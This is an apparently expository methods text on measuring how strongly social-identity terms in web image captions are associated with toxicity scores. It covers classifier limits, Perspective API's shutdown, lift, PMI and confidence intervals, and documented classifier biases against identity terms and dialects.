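All the trained classifiers above learned mainly from comments, posts or sentences, and alt-text is often none of these. It might be "Killer Heels Black Stiletto Size 6 Women Sexy Party Shoes SALE", where "killer" is praise and the rest is there for search engines. Alt-text often has no verb to show who did what to whom. If a string of keywords includes both "Muslim" and "terrorist", a reader can't tell whether it is an accusation, a label for a news photograph or an advertisement for a film, but a classifier will still give it a score.

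Captions also differ in length from the text that toxicity classifiers are trained on. Before scoring sentences from company filings, Wang and Levy checked that their average length, 54 tokens, was similar to that of the training text. Much alt-text would be too short to pass that check. Model-written captions can be too long, because Perspective reads only the first 501 characters, a limit not mentioned in its documentation.

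*From Pixels to Prose* illustrates how hard it is to separate style from content. Detoxify flagged 0.75% of a corpus's original captions but 0.13% of the captions that a model wrote for the dataset. The rewriting may have removed abuse, but it may also have replaced the fragments and crude words that raise Detoxify's scores with tidy descriptive sentences. The two percentages don't show how much each change contributed.

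Sexual text is probably the largest complication. Hong and colleagues estimate that about 130 million of CommonPool's 12.8 billion pairs (1%) come from websites that an internet-services company classes as unsafe for work, even after the developers had filtered the pool for such content. The classifier in *What's In My Big Data?* flagged roughly the same share of LAION-2B-en captions as toxic. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) reports that many comments with high Perspective scores were sexual comments from adult communities, where posters often invite them. The researchers excluded those communities because they wanted to study attacks. A caption auditor who does nothing similar may end up measuring how often a group appears in pornography rather than hostility toward it. Both are worth knowing, so the auditor should report sexually explicit scores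 separately.

Scores also vary by language. *Toxic Bias*, by Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, found that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than text in other languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97. In a multilingual corpus, an identity term that appears mostly in German captions could therefore be linked to higher toxicity scores than one that appears mostly in Hindi captions, even if the captions are equally toxic.

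The training sets also contain far more abuse than captions do. Basile and colleagues deliberately raised the hateful share of their data from about 10% to about 42%, and Jigsaw adjusts Perspective's scores against a set that is half toxic. A score of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that 90% of such captions are toxic. If the scores were accurate on the training data, and only the proportion of hateful text has changed, an auditor can correct them using odds, meaning a probability *p* divided by 1 − *p*:

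corrected odds = odds from the score × (odds of hate in the captions ÷ odds of hate in the training data)

A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9. With 42% hateful text in training and 0.5% in the captions, the corrected odds are 9 × (0.005 ÷ 0.72), or about 0.06, which is a probability of roughly 6%. The real figure could be higher or lower because captions also differ from tweets in style, but the calculation shows why a threshold chosen for tweets can't simply be reused for captions.

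There appears to be no published test of any of these tools on alt-text that people have labelled for toxicity. The closest is a spot check by DataComp's developers, who had no labels and so ran Detoxify on a million random CommonPool captions and inspected the results by hand at several thresholds. A threshold of 0.1 caught most of what they wanted to remove but still missed some unsafe captions, and lower thresholds produced many more false alarms. A rough check like this may be enough for choosing a filter, but it doesn't provide the error rate an auditor needs when reporting the share of captions that are toxic.

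Evidence from other domains is discouraging. In a study cited by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective's F1 for recognising incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress never exceeded 0.33 at any threshold. Some of that failure arose because Perspective wasn't designed to measure incivility, but caption auditors also use it for a purpose it wasn't designed for.

Birhane and colleagues say they wanted a toolkit that was open-source, multilingual, peer-reviewed and actively maintained. These requirements were sensible, but they did not include accuracy on alt-text because nobody had measured it. The team calls for other researchers to repeat the audit with different tools.

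### The end of Perspective API

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another tool. It stopped taking requests for larger quotas after February 2026, which ruled out new audits on the scale of a web corpus well before the closure. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate toxicity tool.

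Perspective's scores were already hard to reproduce. Hartmann and colleagues, who reviewed 241 papers that use or study it, criticize Jigsaw for retraining the model without version numbers or a full record of changes, though they accept that it had good reason to retrain, since slurs and coded language change. Researchers couldn't choose an older model, and often couldn't tell that they were using a new one.

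In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how toxicity scores for the same text changed over time. In February 2023, they rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that its makers had scored by September 2020. The number of openings with a toxicity score above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper reports 49%.

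They then rescored the published outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark less than a year old. The share of outputs scored as toxic changed for 13 models, which altered 24 places in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd, where first is least toxic. Rescoring also made one method for reducing toxicity look worse relative to the others and another look better, so no single adjustment would correct the old results.

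If an auditor scored one corpus with the 2020 model and a successor corpus with the 2023 model, the successor could have received much lower toxicity scores even if its captions were just as abusive. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all the text for every comparison, but nobody will be able to do that after the closure.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 toxicity datasets and benchmarks as a permanent reference. Researchers can use the archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on comments, but it cannot replace scores for a web-scale caption corpus.

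### What could replace it

Perspective's closure probably matters less for caption audits than for research on language models, because Birhane and colleagues and DataComp's developers already used downloadable tools. But Perspective covered more languages than most tools. Hartmann and colleagues report that it performed better than academic hate-speech models on real-world data, though still poorly, and that each replacement they assess involves a trade-off.

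Detoxify uses Jigsaw's definition of toxicity but covers 7 languages, compared with 18 for Jigsaw's Perspective API. The missing languages include German, Japanese and Chinese. Its advantage is that an auditor can save and share the exact model.

OpenAI's moderation service is free and has 13 fixed categories, but OpenAI can change the model without changing the service's name. An auditor who switched to it would depend on one company as much as Perspective's users did.

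Llama Guard, from Meta, and ShieldGemma, from Google, are downloadable language models that judge text against a written policy. Auditors can write their own definition of toxicity instead of accepting a fixed one, but their definitions then differ, and researchers rarely track versions of their prompts. Hartmann and colleagues want anyone who uses a language model as a judge to publish its settings and full instructions.

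Hartmann and colleagues' larger proposal is for researchers to own the tool. Academic associations would set up a permanent group to maintain versioned classifiers for each language, with separate ones for concepts such as toxicity and hate speech. The classifiers would also take context into account, which for a caption could include the web page and the picture. Hartmann and colleagues concede that nobody has found a lasting way to pay for this, and they don't estimate the cost.

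In the meantime they recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with scores calibrated to match observed rates. Human labeling of captions is feasible on a small scale. Because so few captions are toxic, an auditor can draw a few hundred from each band of scores rather than sampling at random, ask people from the groups concerned to label them, and weight the results by the number of captions in each band. This would take days rather than months and would measure the classifier's error rate on the text it is scoring.

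## Calculating how strongly a term is associated with toxic text

After matching and scoring, an auditor knows which identity terms each caption contains and how toxic the classifier rated it. The auditor then combines these results to calculate how strongly each term is associated with toxic text. The arithmetic is simple, but several choices can make the same association look large or small.

### The SoUnD specification

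Díaz and colleagues describe this step in a specification called "Social Identity Terms X Offensive Speech". Its inputs are a list of identity terms and a classifier for offensive speech. For each term, the auditor calculates the distribution of toxicity scores, meaning how many of the texts containing that term score near 0, how many near 0.1, and so on up to 1. They suggest that the auditor flag high toxicity, and consider rebalancing the data if tests of a model also show a harmful association.

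A full distribution is more useful than a single figure because readers can apply their own threshold to it. But the specification doesn't define "high" or name a baseline. Díaz and colleagues suggest Perspective API as the classifier and note that it measures toxicity rather than offensive speech. They rate the effort as low, but say their ratings reflect tools made mainly for English and Western data.

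The two worked examples, on C4 and LAION-400M, use other checks from the framework. In C4, the words most associated with terms for old age included "dementia" and "degeneration". A toxicity classifier would probably give a sentence about dementia care a low score, so a toxicity audit could miss that a corpus mentions a group mainly as ill.

### From counts to lift

The calculation needs four counts. Let *N* be the number of captions in the corpus and *K* the number that the classifier flags as toxic. Let *n* be the number of captions containing the term and *k* the number of those that the classifier flags. In these symbols,

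lift = (*k* ÷ *n*) ÷ (*K* ÷ *N*)

In an invented example, a corpus has 10 million captions, and the classifier flags 30,000 of them, or 0.3%. A term occurs in 20,000 captions, of which the classifier flags 300, or 1.5%. The term's lift is therefore 1.5% divided by 0.3%, or 5. If the term were unrelated to toxicity, the auditor would expect about 60 flagged captions, so the actual count is about 240 higher than expected by chance.

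A term's toxic share can't exceed 100%, so its lift can't exceed 1 divided by the corpus's base rate, or 333 in this example. *What's In My Big Data?* used a classifier to flag toxic text, and the shares it flagged give a maximum lift of about 92 for LAION-2B-en and 17 for C4. Anyone comparing lifts between corpora therefore needs the base rates too.

### Pointwise mutual information

Some papers report pointwise mutual information (PMI) instead of lift. *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information* (2022) gives the usual formula for two events *x* and *y*:

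PMI(*x*, *y*) = log [ P(*x*, *y*) ÷ ( P(*x*) P(*y*) ) ]

In a caption audit, *x* is "the caption contains the term" and *y* is "the classifier flags the caption". The three probabilities are then *k*/*N*, *n*/*N* and *K*/*N*. Putting them into the formula and cancelling gives

PMI = log [ (*k*/*n*) ÷ (*K*/*N*) ] = log (lift)

So PMI contains the same information as lift, but on a different scale. With logarithms to base 2, a lift of 5 becomes 2.32, a lift of 1 becomes 0, and a lift of one fifth becomes −2.32. This scale is useful for charts because it shows positive and negative associations symmetrically.

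In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge and colleagues used PMI to examine which identity terms were associated with removal by C4's blocklist. Terms for sexual orientation had the highest values, above those for race and ethnicity. The researchers then read 50 of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% and 36%, respectively, were neither offensive nor sexual. PMI showed a real association with removal but could not show how much of it came from harmless pages.

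PMI also doesn't reflect how much evidence supports an association. *Improving Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI) by Incorporating Significant Co-occurrence* (2013) points out that PMI uses only probabilities and so overvalues rare pairs. In the invented corpus, a term that occurs only once, in a flagged caption, has a lift of 333. An auditor who ranks terms by lift or PMI will often find such chance co-occurrences at the top.

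Normalised PMI divides PMI by −log P(*x*, *y*), which keeps it between −1 and 1. *On Suspicious Coincidences* credits the formula to a 2009 paper by Bouma. *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2021) recommends normalising because some association measures favour common labels and others favour rare ones, which makes gaps hard to compare between labels of very different frequency. Normalised PMI is harder to interpret than lift, because a lift of 5 means "five times as often as expected by chance", while a normalised PMI of 0.15 can't be put so simply.

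An auditor may want to compare two groups with each other rather than with the whole corpus. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021) does this for word associations by subtracting one PMI from the other. For captions, the base rate then cancels, leaving the logarithm of the ratio of the two groups' toxic shares. The paper shows that an odds ratio approximates its measure. The approximation works well for rare events. For example, shares of 1.5% and 0.3% have a ratio of 5 and an odds ratio of 5.06.

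### How far to trust a small count

Suppose the invented corpus also contains a rarer term that appears in 200 captions, 3 of them flagged. Its toxic share is also 1.5% and its lift is also 5, but if only 1 caption had been flagged, the lift would have been 1.7.

A confidence interval shows this difference. The textbook version takes the share and adds and subtracts a margin, which for 3 out of 200 gives −0.2% to 3.2%. A negative share is impossible. The interval that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927 avoids the problem and works much better for small counts. With *s* = *k*/*n* for the toxic share and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

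( *s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) ÷ ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

| Invented example | Common term | Rare term |
|---|---|---|
| Captions with the term | 20,000 | 200 |
| Flagged | 300 | 3 |
| Toxic share | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Lift | 5 | 5 |
| PMI (base 2) | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Normalised PMI | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Wilson interval for the share | 1.3% to 1.7% | 0.5% to 4.3% |
| The same interval as a lift | 4.5 to 5.6 | 1.7 to 14.4 |

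The last row treats the base rate as exact, which is reasonable given 30,000 flagged captions. Normalised PMI differs slightly between the two terms, but only because one is rarer, and it gives no range of plausible values.

Finding no toxic captions for a rare term is weak evidence that the term isn't associated with toxic text. If the classifier flags none of the 200 captions, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 1.9%, so the true share could still be six times the base rate.

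If the auditor scored a random sample, the interval describes uncertainty about the whole corpus. If the auditor scored every caption, 300 out of 20,000 is an exact count, and the interval only makes sense if the corpus is treated as one sample of what the web might have supplied. In both cases, the interval accounts only for chance variation. Classifier errors need a separate correction, and scoring more captions won't remove them.

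### Mean score or share above a threshold

An auditor can average the toxicity scores of captions containing a term or calculate the share that exceed a threshold, and the two methods can rank terms differently. Suppose every caption with term A scores 0.08, while 95% of captions with term B score 0.02 and 5% score 0.9. The mean is higher for A (0.08 against 0.064), but at a threshold of 0.5, the toxic share is zero for A and 5% for B. The mean makes B look safer, which would mislead an auditor concerned about abusive captions.

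The mean toxicity score of the captions containing a term uses every score, so it is steadier for rare terms than the share of those captions that score above a threshold. However, the mean can also shift because a classifier gives slightly higher scores to thousands of harmless captions. The share is easier to check, since anyone can read the flagged captions. The Hate Content Rate in *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) is one such share.

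Using a share means choosing a threshold, and lift can rise or fall as the threshold changes. These figures are invented:

| Threshold | Toxic share, all captions | Toxic share, captions with the term | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 1 |

The pattern would arise if the term often appeared in fairly rude captions but no more often than usual in vicious ones. All three lifts are correct, so an auditor who publishes only one has in effect chosen the finding. Publishing the results at several thresholds takes almost no extra work, because the scores already exist.

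Very high thresholds and narrow categories also leave few captions to count. In *From Pixels to Prose*, Detoxify's scores for severe toxicity, identity attacks and threats each exceeded 0.2 for fewer than 0.01% of the model-written captions. At that rate, a term with 20,000 captions would have fewer than two flagged captions in each category. In a corpus like that, the "identity attack" category would support conclusions only about very common terms, even though it seems ideal for this kind of audit.

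Stranisci and Hardmeier's results show how much the choice of tool matters. They applied several filters to web sentences that named people from Wikidata and recorded the share each would remove. The last column gives the share for Western women divided by the share for Western men.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 1.8 |
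| Refined Hatebase list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.9% | About 1.3 |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 1.2 |
| fastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 3 |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.52% | 4.2 |

All five filters removed Western women's sentences more often than Western men's, so the direction of that gap is fairly convincing. Its size is much less certain, since the ratio ranges from 1.2 to 4.2. The group with the highest share of sentences removed was post-colonial women with Hatebase and Western women with the other four filters.

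### What to compare the term with

The lift of 5 in the example compares captions containing the term with all captions, and many captions in a scraped corpus describe objects. *What's In My Big Data?* reports that Shopify, Amazon and eBay are among the most common sources of LAION-2B-en's text, and a caption about a kettle is unlikely to contain abuse. Almost any word for a kind of person may therefore appear to be associated with toxic text when compared with the corpus average.

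Suppose that 2 million of the 10 million invented captions mention a person, and that 24,000 of the 30,000 flagged captions are among them. The toxic share of captions about people is then 1.2%. Against this baseline, the common term's lift falls from 5 to 1.25. The rare term's interval of 0.5% to 4.3% now includes the baseline, so the auditor can no longer say whether captions with that term are toxic more often than other captions about people.

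Both comparisons are legitimate. A lift of 5 means that text naming the group is much more toxic than the corpus as a whole, while a lift of 1.25 means that it is only a little more toxic than text about people in general. Readers who ask about bias usually want the second comparison. It takes more work, because the auditor has to find captions about people, using a list of nouns such as "player" and "bride" and software that recognises names.

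Lift also understates the association for very common terms, because their captions form part of the baseline. If "woman" appeared in half of all captions about people, and 2% of those captions were toxic against 1% of the rest, the baseline would be 1.5% and the lift only 1.33. Comparing captions that contain the term with captions that don't would give 2, which is a more natural result. For a term in 0.2% of captions, the two methods give almost exactly the same result.

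Lift also combines all the websites in the corpus, which can hide differences between them. Dodge and colleagues found such differences when they measured sentiment (positive or negative tone) in C4 paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" or "Arab". Of the words with a clear tone, 73.2% were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7% near "Arab", a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The gap was 4.5 points in New York Times articles and disappeared in Al Jazeera articles. With two other sentiment word lists, the gap across C4 was 2.0 and 1.4 points. A caption audit could also separate shops, news sites and pornography sites to see whether one kind of site accounts for most of a term's lift.

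### Duplicates

*What's In My Big Data?* found that 1.25 billion of the 2.32 billion captions in LAION-2B-en exactly match at least one other caption. These matching captions contain only 342 million different texts, and "Front Cover" alone appears about a million times. LAION-400M's builders removed duplicate image-text pairs, but the same caption can still appear with many different images.

Duplicate captions make an auditor overconfident, because the Wilson formula assumes that captions are independent. If the rare term's three flagged captions are copies of one text, for example because one seller used the same rude title for three T-shirts, the auditor has only 1 flagged caption out of 198. The toxic share falls to 0.5%, and the interval becomes 0.1% to 2.8%, which includes the base rate of 0.3%.

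Deleting all duplicates isn't always right, however, because a model trains on every copy, and the full count better reflects the data it learns from. The number of distinct texts is a better guide to how much evidence the auditor has, so the simplest solution is to report both counts.

### Many terms at once

A 95% interval misses the true value about 5% of the time. An auditor who tests all 594 HolisticBias terms should expect roughly 30 to differ from the base rate by chance, even if no term has a real association with toxicity. Testing all 176,121 pairs of terms would produce about 8,800 such chance differences. Díaz and colleagues warn that running every possible association check would produce too many results to handle, and advise teams to choose checks that suit their purpose.

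The Bonferroni correction, the standard cautious remedy, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 594 terms, this raises *z* in the Wilson formula from 1.96 to 3.93. The common term's interval widens to between 1.2% and 1.9%, still far above the base rate. The rare term's interval widens to between 0.2% and 9.7%, which includes the base rate. Although the two terms have the same lift, only the common term's result supports a headline finding.

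Corrections for multiple testing can't help if the auditor tests hundreds of terms and publishes only the ten most striking results. Readers need the full list, including the terms for which the auditor found no association.

### Scoring whole documents: Llama 2

People auditing text-only corpora had to choose how much text to score at a time. In *Llama 2*, Meta's developers took a random 10% of their English training documents, scored each line with a HateBERT classifier trained on ToxiGen, and averaged the line scores for each document. About 0.2% of documents scored 0.5 or more, which the developers call a small amount of toxicity. They had deliberately left such text in, partly because heavy filtering can remove text about some groups.

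Averaging scores across a page hides isolated abuse. If one line of a 50-line page scores 0.95 and the others score 0.01, the page's average is about 0.03. The 0.2% figure therefore counts only pages that are toxic almost throughout, and is a poor estimate of how many pages contain a toxic line.

Labeling a whole document toxic when any part of it is toxic creates the reverse problem. Suppose each ten-word stretch of text has an independent 0.3% chance of being toxic. A 500-word page would then have a 14% chance of containing at least one toxic stretch. A page that did would be counted as toxic for every group it names, even if the abuse was forty lines away from the identity term. The 14% base rate would also cap the lift at about 7.

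Meta's developers also counted identity terms, but they never combined those counts with the toxicity scores. Their figures imply that "Jewish" occurs in about 1% of documents. If 0.2% of all documents are toxic, anywhere from zero to about 19% of the documents mentioning "Jewish" could be toxic. The analysis therefore doesn't show whether documents that name a particular group are more likely to be toxic.

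### Scoring the sentence around the term: BeanCounter

*BeanCounter*, Wang and Levy's study of company filings, measured toxicity in sentences containing an identity term. Wang and Levy expected toxic text to be most common in these sentences, and argued that it is so rare overall that random sampling may miss the worst of it. They assigned a sentence with several terms to the longest one. They scored each sentence with Perspective API, after an informal check suggested that this was more accurate than scoring longer passages or using the kind of classifier in *Llama 2*.

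Wang and Levy compared the filings with C4. They counted the sentences for each term in the filings and drew the same number at random from C4, because the terms appear at different rates in the two corpora. Otherwise, the filings could have seemed less toxic overall just because "American" appears in them more often and "gay" less often. For the 25 terms they report, average toxicity was 59% to 90% lower in the filings. The difference was statistically significant for every term except "heterosexual".

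| Term | Mean toxicity, company filings | Mean toxicity, C4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| heterosexual | 0.054 | 0.139 | −61% |
| lesbian | 0.011 | 0.109 | −90% |
| gay | 0.032 | 0.094 | −66% |
| Christian | 0.010 | 0.077 | −87% |
| Asian | 0.012 | 0.053 | −77% |
| LGBTQ | 0.005 | 0.036 | −86% |
| European | 0.011 | 0.026 | −59% |

This is good evidence that the filings are milder than web text. Wang and Levy also read the highest-scoring sentences. Those in the filings described subjects such as animal breeding, medical conditions and breaches of ethics policies, whereas those in C4 tended to attack particular groups.

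The figures are much weaker evidence about how C4 treats one group compared with another. "Heterosexual" has the highest mean of the 25 terms in both corpora. The reason may be sexual vocabulary in the same sentences, and is unlikely to be hostility towards heterosexual people. The mean for "LGBTQ" in C4 is less than half that for "gay", probably because writers use the initialism in more formal text. Wang and Levy ask how likely the text around an identity term is to be toxic, but that likelihood can't be calculated from a mean.

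They also don't report a baseline from sentences without identity terms, so nobody can calculate a lift from the results. They do cite a mean toxicity score of 0.10 for random passages from the training data of Gopher, an earlier language model from DeepMind. Only two of the 25 terms exceed that mean in C4, but this is weak evidence that text naming social groups is usually less toxic than random text, because the Gopher passages came from a different corpus, were 100 tokens long and may have been scored with a different version of Perspective. A baseline should come from the same corpus and use the same tool and length of text.

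### When the text is ten words long

When auditing captions, the auditor doesn't have to choose between scoring lines, sentences or documents, because the caption is usually the only sensible unit. Each caption gets one score, so no averaging is needed, and any abusive word is within a few words of the identity term. A flagged caption is therefore more likely than a flagged web page to be about the group it names, and a person can check it in seconds.

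Keyword lists are an exception. A caption such as "gay lesbian trans muslim jewish funny offensive sticker" counts towards five groups, although it makes no statement about any of them. Wang and Levy's longest-term rule would assign it to "lesbian" because that word has the most letters. Counting the caption for every term is fairer, but the same captions then raise the lift of several terms together, and a reader might mistake one spammer's captions for five separate findings.

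Near-duplicates are also harder to find. Wang and Levy removed documents that were at least 80% similar, measured by shared 5-grams (overlapping runs of five items, usually words). A ten-word caption has only six 5-grams. Two such captions that differ only in the last word share five of the seven distinct 5-grams between them, or 71%, so the method would keep both. Sellers produce captions like these when they list a shirt in another size or colour.

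The identity term also makes up far more of the text in a short caption. In Wang and Levy's sentences it was typically one or two tokens out of 54, but it is a tenth of the words in a ten-word caption and the whole text of the caption "Muslim woman". If a classifier reacts to the word "Muslim" itself, that reaction would raise the lift even if every caption were harmless, and the effect is likely to be larger in shorter captions.

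## Classifier errors on captions that mention a social group

Toxicity classifiers learn from labelled comments that mention some groups mostly to insult them. A classifier can then predict the labels fairly well by treating such a group's name as evidence of toxicity. If an auditor runs the classifier on captions, a high lift for that name may reflect the training comments and reveal little about the corpus.

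### How a small error becomes a large gap

Suppose that 0.3% of captions containing term A are toxic, and that the same is true of term B. A classifier catches 80% of the toxic captions for both terms, a figure known as its sensitivity. It wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless captions with A and 1% of those with B. Both false-positive rates look low. The auditor, who sees only the flags, measures

measured share = sensitivity × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

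| Per 100,000 captions (invented) | Term A | Term B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 300 | 300 |
| Toxic and flagged | 240 | 240 |
| Harmless but flagged | 100 | 997 |
| All flagged | 340 | 1,237 |
| Measured toxic share | 0.34% | 1.24% |

The classifier flags captions with term B as toxic 3.6 times as often as captions with term A, although the two groups are equally likely to be toxic. Four in five of the flagged captions with B are harmless. False positives distort the comparison this much because harmless captions outnumber toxic ones by more than 300 to 1. Missed toxic captions matter much less. If the classifier caught only 70% of the toxic captions with term B, the share flagged would fall by just 0.03 percentage points. A caption audit therefore needs false-positive rates that match across terms to within a small fraction of a percentage point.

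### Early evidence

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced the problem to a set of 127,820 labelled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, which gives the word a lift of 6. Classifiers trained on these comments gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man".

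The team wrote template sentences with a gap for an identity term, so that they could separate the term's effect from that of the surrounding text. "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" is harmless whatever goes in the gap, and "I hate all ___" is toxic. Filling the gaps with about 50 terms produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every term appears in the same sentences, so if the classifier wrongly flags more of the harmless ones for "gay" than for "tall", the word itself must be causing the difference.

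The team then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, all containing the worst-affected terms. This reduced the total gap between the terms' false-positive rates and the overall rate by 29%. Adding the same number of random passages did not reduce it.

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, compared the first and sixth versions of Perspective's toxicity model on similar templates. They calculated how often a harmless sentence containing a given term scored lower than a toxic sentence without it. For "homosexual", the first version ordered the two correctly 43% of the time, worse than chance, and the sixth version 91% of the time. For "gay", the figure rose from 57% to 84%.

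However, when both sentences contained "gay", even the first version was right 98% of the time. A classifier can therefore sort captions about one group very well and still be useless for an association audit, which compares groups.

Borkan and colleagues also tested both versions on real news comments, after asking crowd workers to label 450,000 of them for the groups mentioned. The bias was larger than in the templates. In the first version, it was also worse in comments of under 100 characters, which is a concern for scoring captions because they are often short. The sixth version did better on short comments mentioning most groups, but not on those mentioning Black or Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless training examples.

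The same labels show that some of the association was real. Human raters called 28.4% of the comments mentioning gay people toxic, compared with 8.0% of all comments. An auditor would therefore have been wrong to dismiss every high score for "gay" as classifier bias.

Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, trained several simple classifiers on half of these news comments. The false-positive rate was 2% to 4% for comments that mentioned any identity and 1% to 2% for the rest. Rebalancing the training data narrowed the ratio between the two rates but raised both. For the simplest model, they rose to 10% for comments that mentioned an identity and 6% for the rest. With a 10% false-positive rate, false flags would far outnumber correct ones in a corpus where 0.3% of the texts are toxic, though that rate might be acceptable to a moderator who reviews every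 flag.

Disability terms have a similar effect. Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, report these Perspective scores:

| Sentence | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| I am a tall person. | 0.03 |
| I am a person. | 0.08 |
| I am a blind person. | 0.39 |
| I am a deaf person. | 0.44 |
| I am a person with mental illness. | 0.62 |

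They also took 1,000 sentences from Reddit and replaced "he" or "she" with each of 56 phrases for disabled people. Phrases that US guidelines recommend, such as "a person with dyslexia", raised the score by only 0.007 on average, while phrases the guidelines advise against raised it by 0.057. The effect was much smaller than in the table, probably because ordinary sentences contain other words that affect the score.

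The training data was again the likely source. Raters had labelled 21% of the 4,889 news comments that mentioned mental illness as toxic. Words such as "homeless", "guns" and "drugs" were also much more common in comments that mentioned mental illness than in other comments.

A classifier can also penalise a group by wrongly flagging text in a dialect that many of its members use, even when the text doesn't name the group. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) trained a classifier on a popular set of labelled tweets. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of those in African-American English and 9.0% of those in the English typical of white users. If captions containing "Black" are in African-American English more often than other captions are, the same error would raise the term's lift.

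Even those figures may understate the problem, because they depend on the annotators' labels being correct. Sap and colleagues asked new annotators whether tweets could offend anyone, on a scale from 0 (no) to 1 (yes). The average for tweets in African-American English was 0.55, but it fell to 0.44 when the instructions mentioned the dialect. The original annotators probably labelled some tweets offensive only because they didn't recognise the dialect.

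All of these studies except Sap and colleagues' examined one kind of identity at a time or a fixed list of terms. Raman, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Centering the Margins*, instead looked for comments about unusual groups or unusual combinations of groups. They tested Perspective and two open hate-speech models and found errors up to 70.4% larger on these comments than on others. An auditor should therefore expect less reliable scores for "deaf Muslim woman" than for "woman".

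### How far the error has shrunk

Dialect still causes errors. *How AI Fails* (2025) plots a toxicity model's false-positive rate across all thresholds and shows a higher rate for African-American English at all but the most extreme ones.

Language models used as judges do much better on template sentences. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four models from Chinese companies on HateCheck, a public set of 3,728 short test cases. It includes 421 templates that appear in identical form for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. For each group, Wang and Song calculated

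excess error = error rate for the group − average error rate for the other six groups

using only these shared templates. Most differences in false positives turned out to be small. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, had wrongly flagged 10.4% of all the harmless test cases about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 errors were on slurs that Black speakers have reclaimed, and HateCheck includes such cases for only some groups. On the shared templates, the excess error fell to 3.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 0.2 to 7.8.

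This is progress since 2017, when a classifier could flag "I am a gay man" as toxic. However, only 96 of the shared templates are harmless, so a single mistake changes a group's false-positive rate by about one percentage point. HateCheck is therefore too small to detect a 0.9-point gap like the one between terms A and B in the invented example, which was enough to produce a 3.6-fold difference in measured toxicity between two equally toxic sets of captions.

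Results on real comments are less reassuring. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) asked nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate 5,990 social media comments that human annotators had already rated. They used a statistical model that separates how hateful a comment is from how strict each rater is. On a set of 70 comments, all nine models flagged signs of hate more readily than the median human. In a comparison of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag hate less readily.

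The models' thresholds for labeling a comment as hateful also depended on the group it targeted. Of 126 combinations of model and target group, 82 showed a statistically significant difference. All nine models labeled comments targeting Muslims as hateful more readily than expected, and most labeled comments targeting gay people as hateful less readily than expected. The bias for gay people was therefore the opposite of the early classifiers' bias. Many of these comments are genuinely abusive, so the results don't measure false-positive rates for harmless mentions. But an auditor who used one of these models to compare "Muslim" with "gay" would probably find a wider gap than human raters would.

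Other errors are unrelated to slurs or group names. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, found that larger models wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments, but about half of GPT-4o's false positives contained no offensive word. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged "Yes you are". Short texts without context seem especially prone to this, and a caption separated from its picture has very little context. The researchers also found that adding a topic cue before a harmless comment could change the false-positive rate. Keywords in alt-text might have the same effect.

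Language models tend to label harmless comments that contain "you" as toxic, often enough to create a trend that doesn't exist. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) compared models' labels with human labels on 1.25 million news comments. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the harmless comments without "you" and 51% of those that contained it four or more times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Replies deep in a conversation contain "you" more often, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising with each level of reply, while human labels showed a slight fall.

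Captions rarely address anyone, except for slogans on mugs and T-shirts, so this tendency may do little harm. The 12% is more worrying because if a model wrongly flagged harmless captions at near that rate, nearly all its flags would be false, and small differences between groups would decide the ranking.

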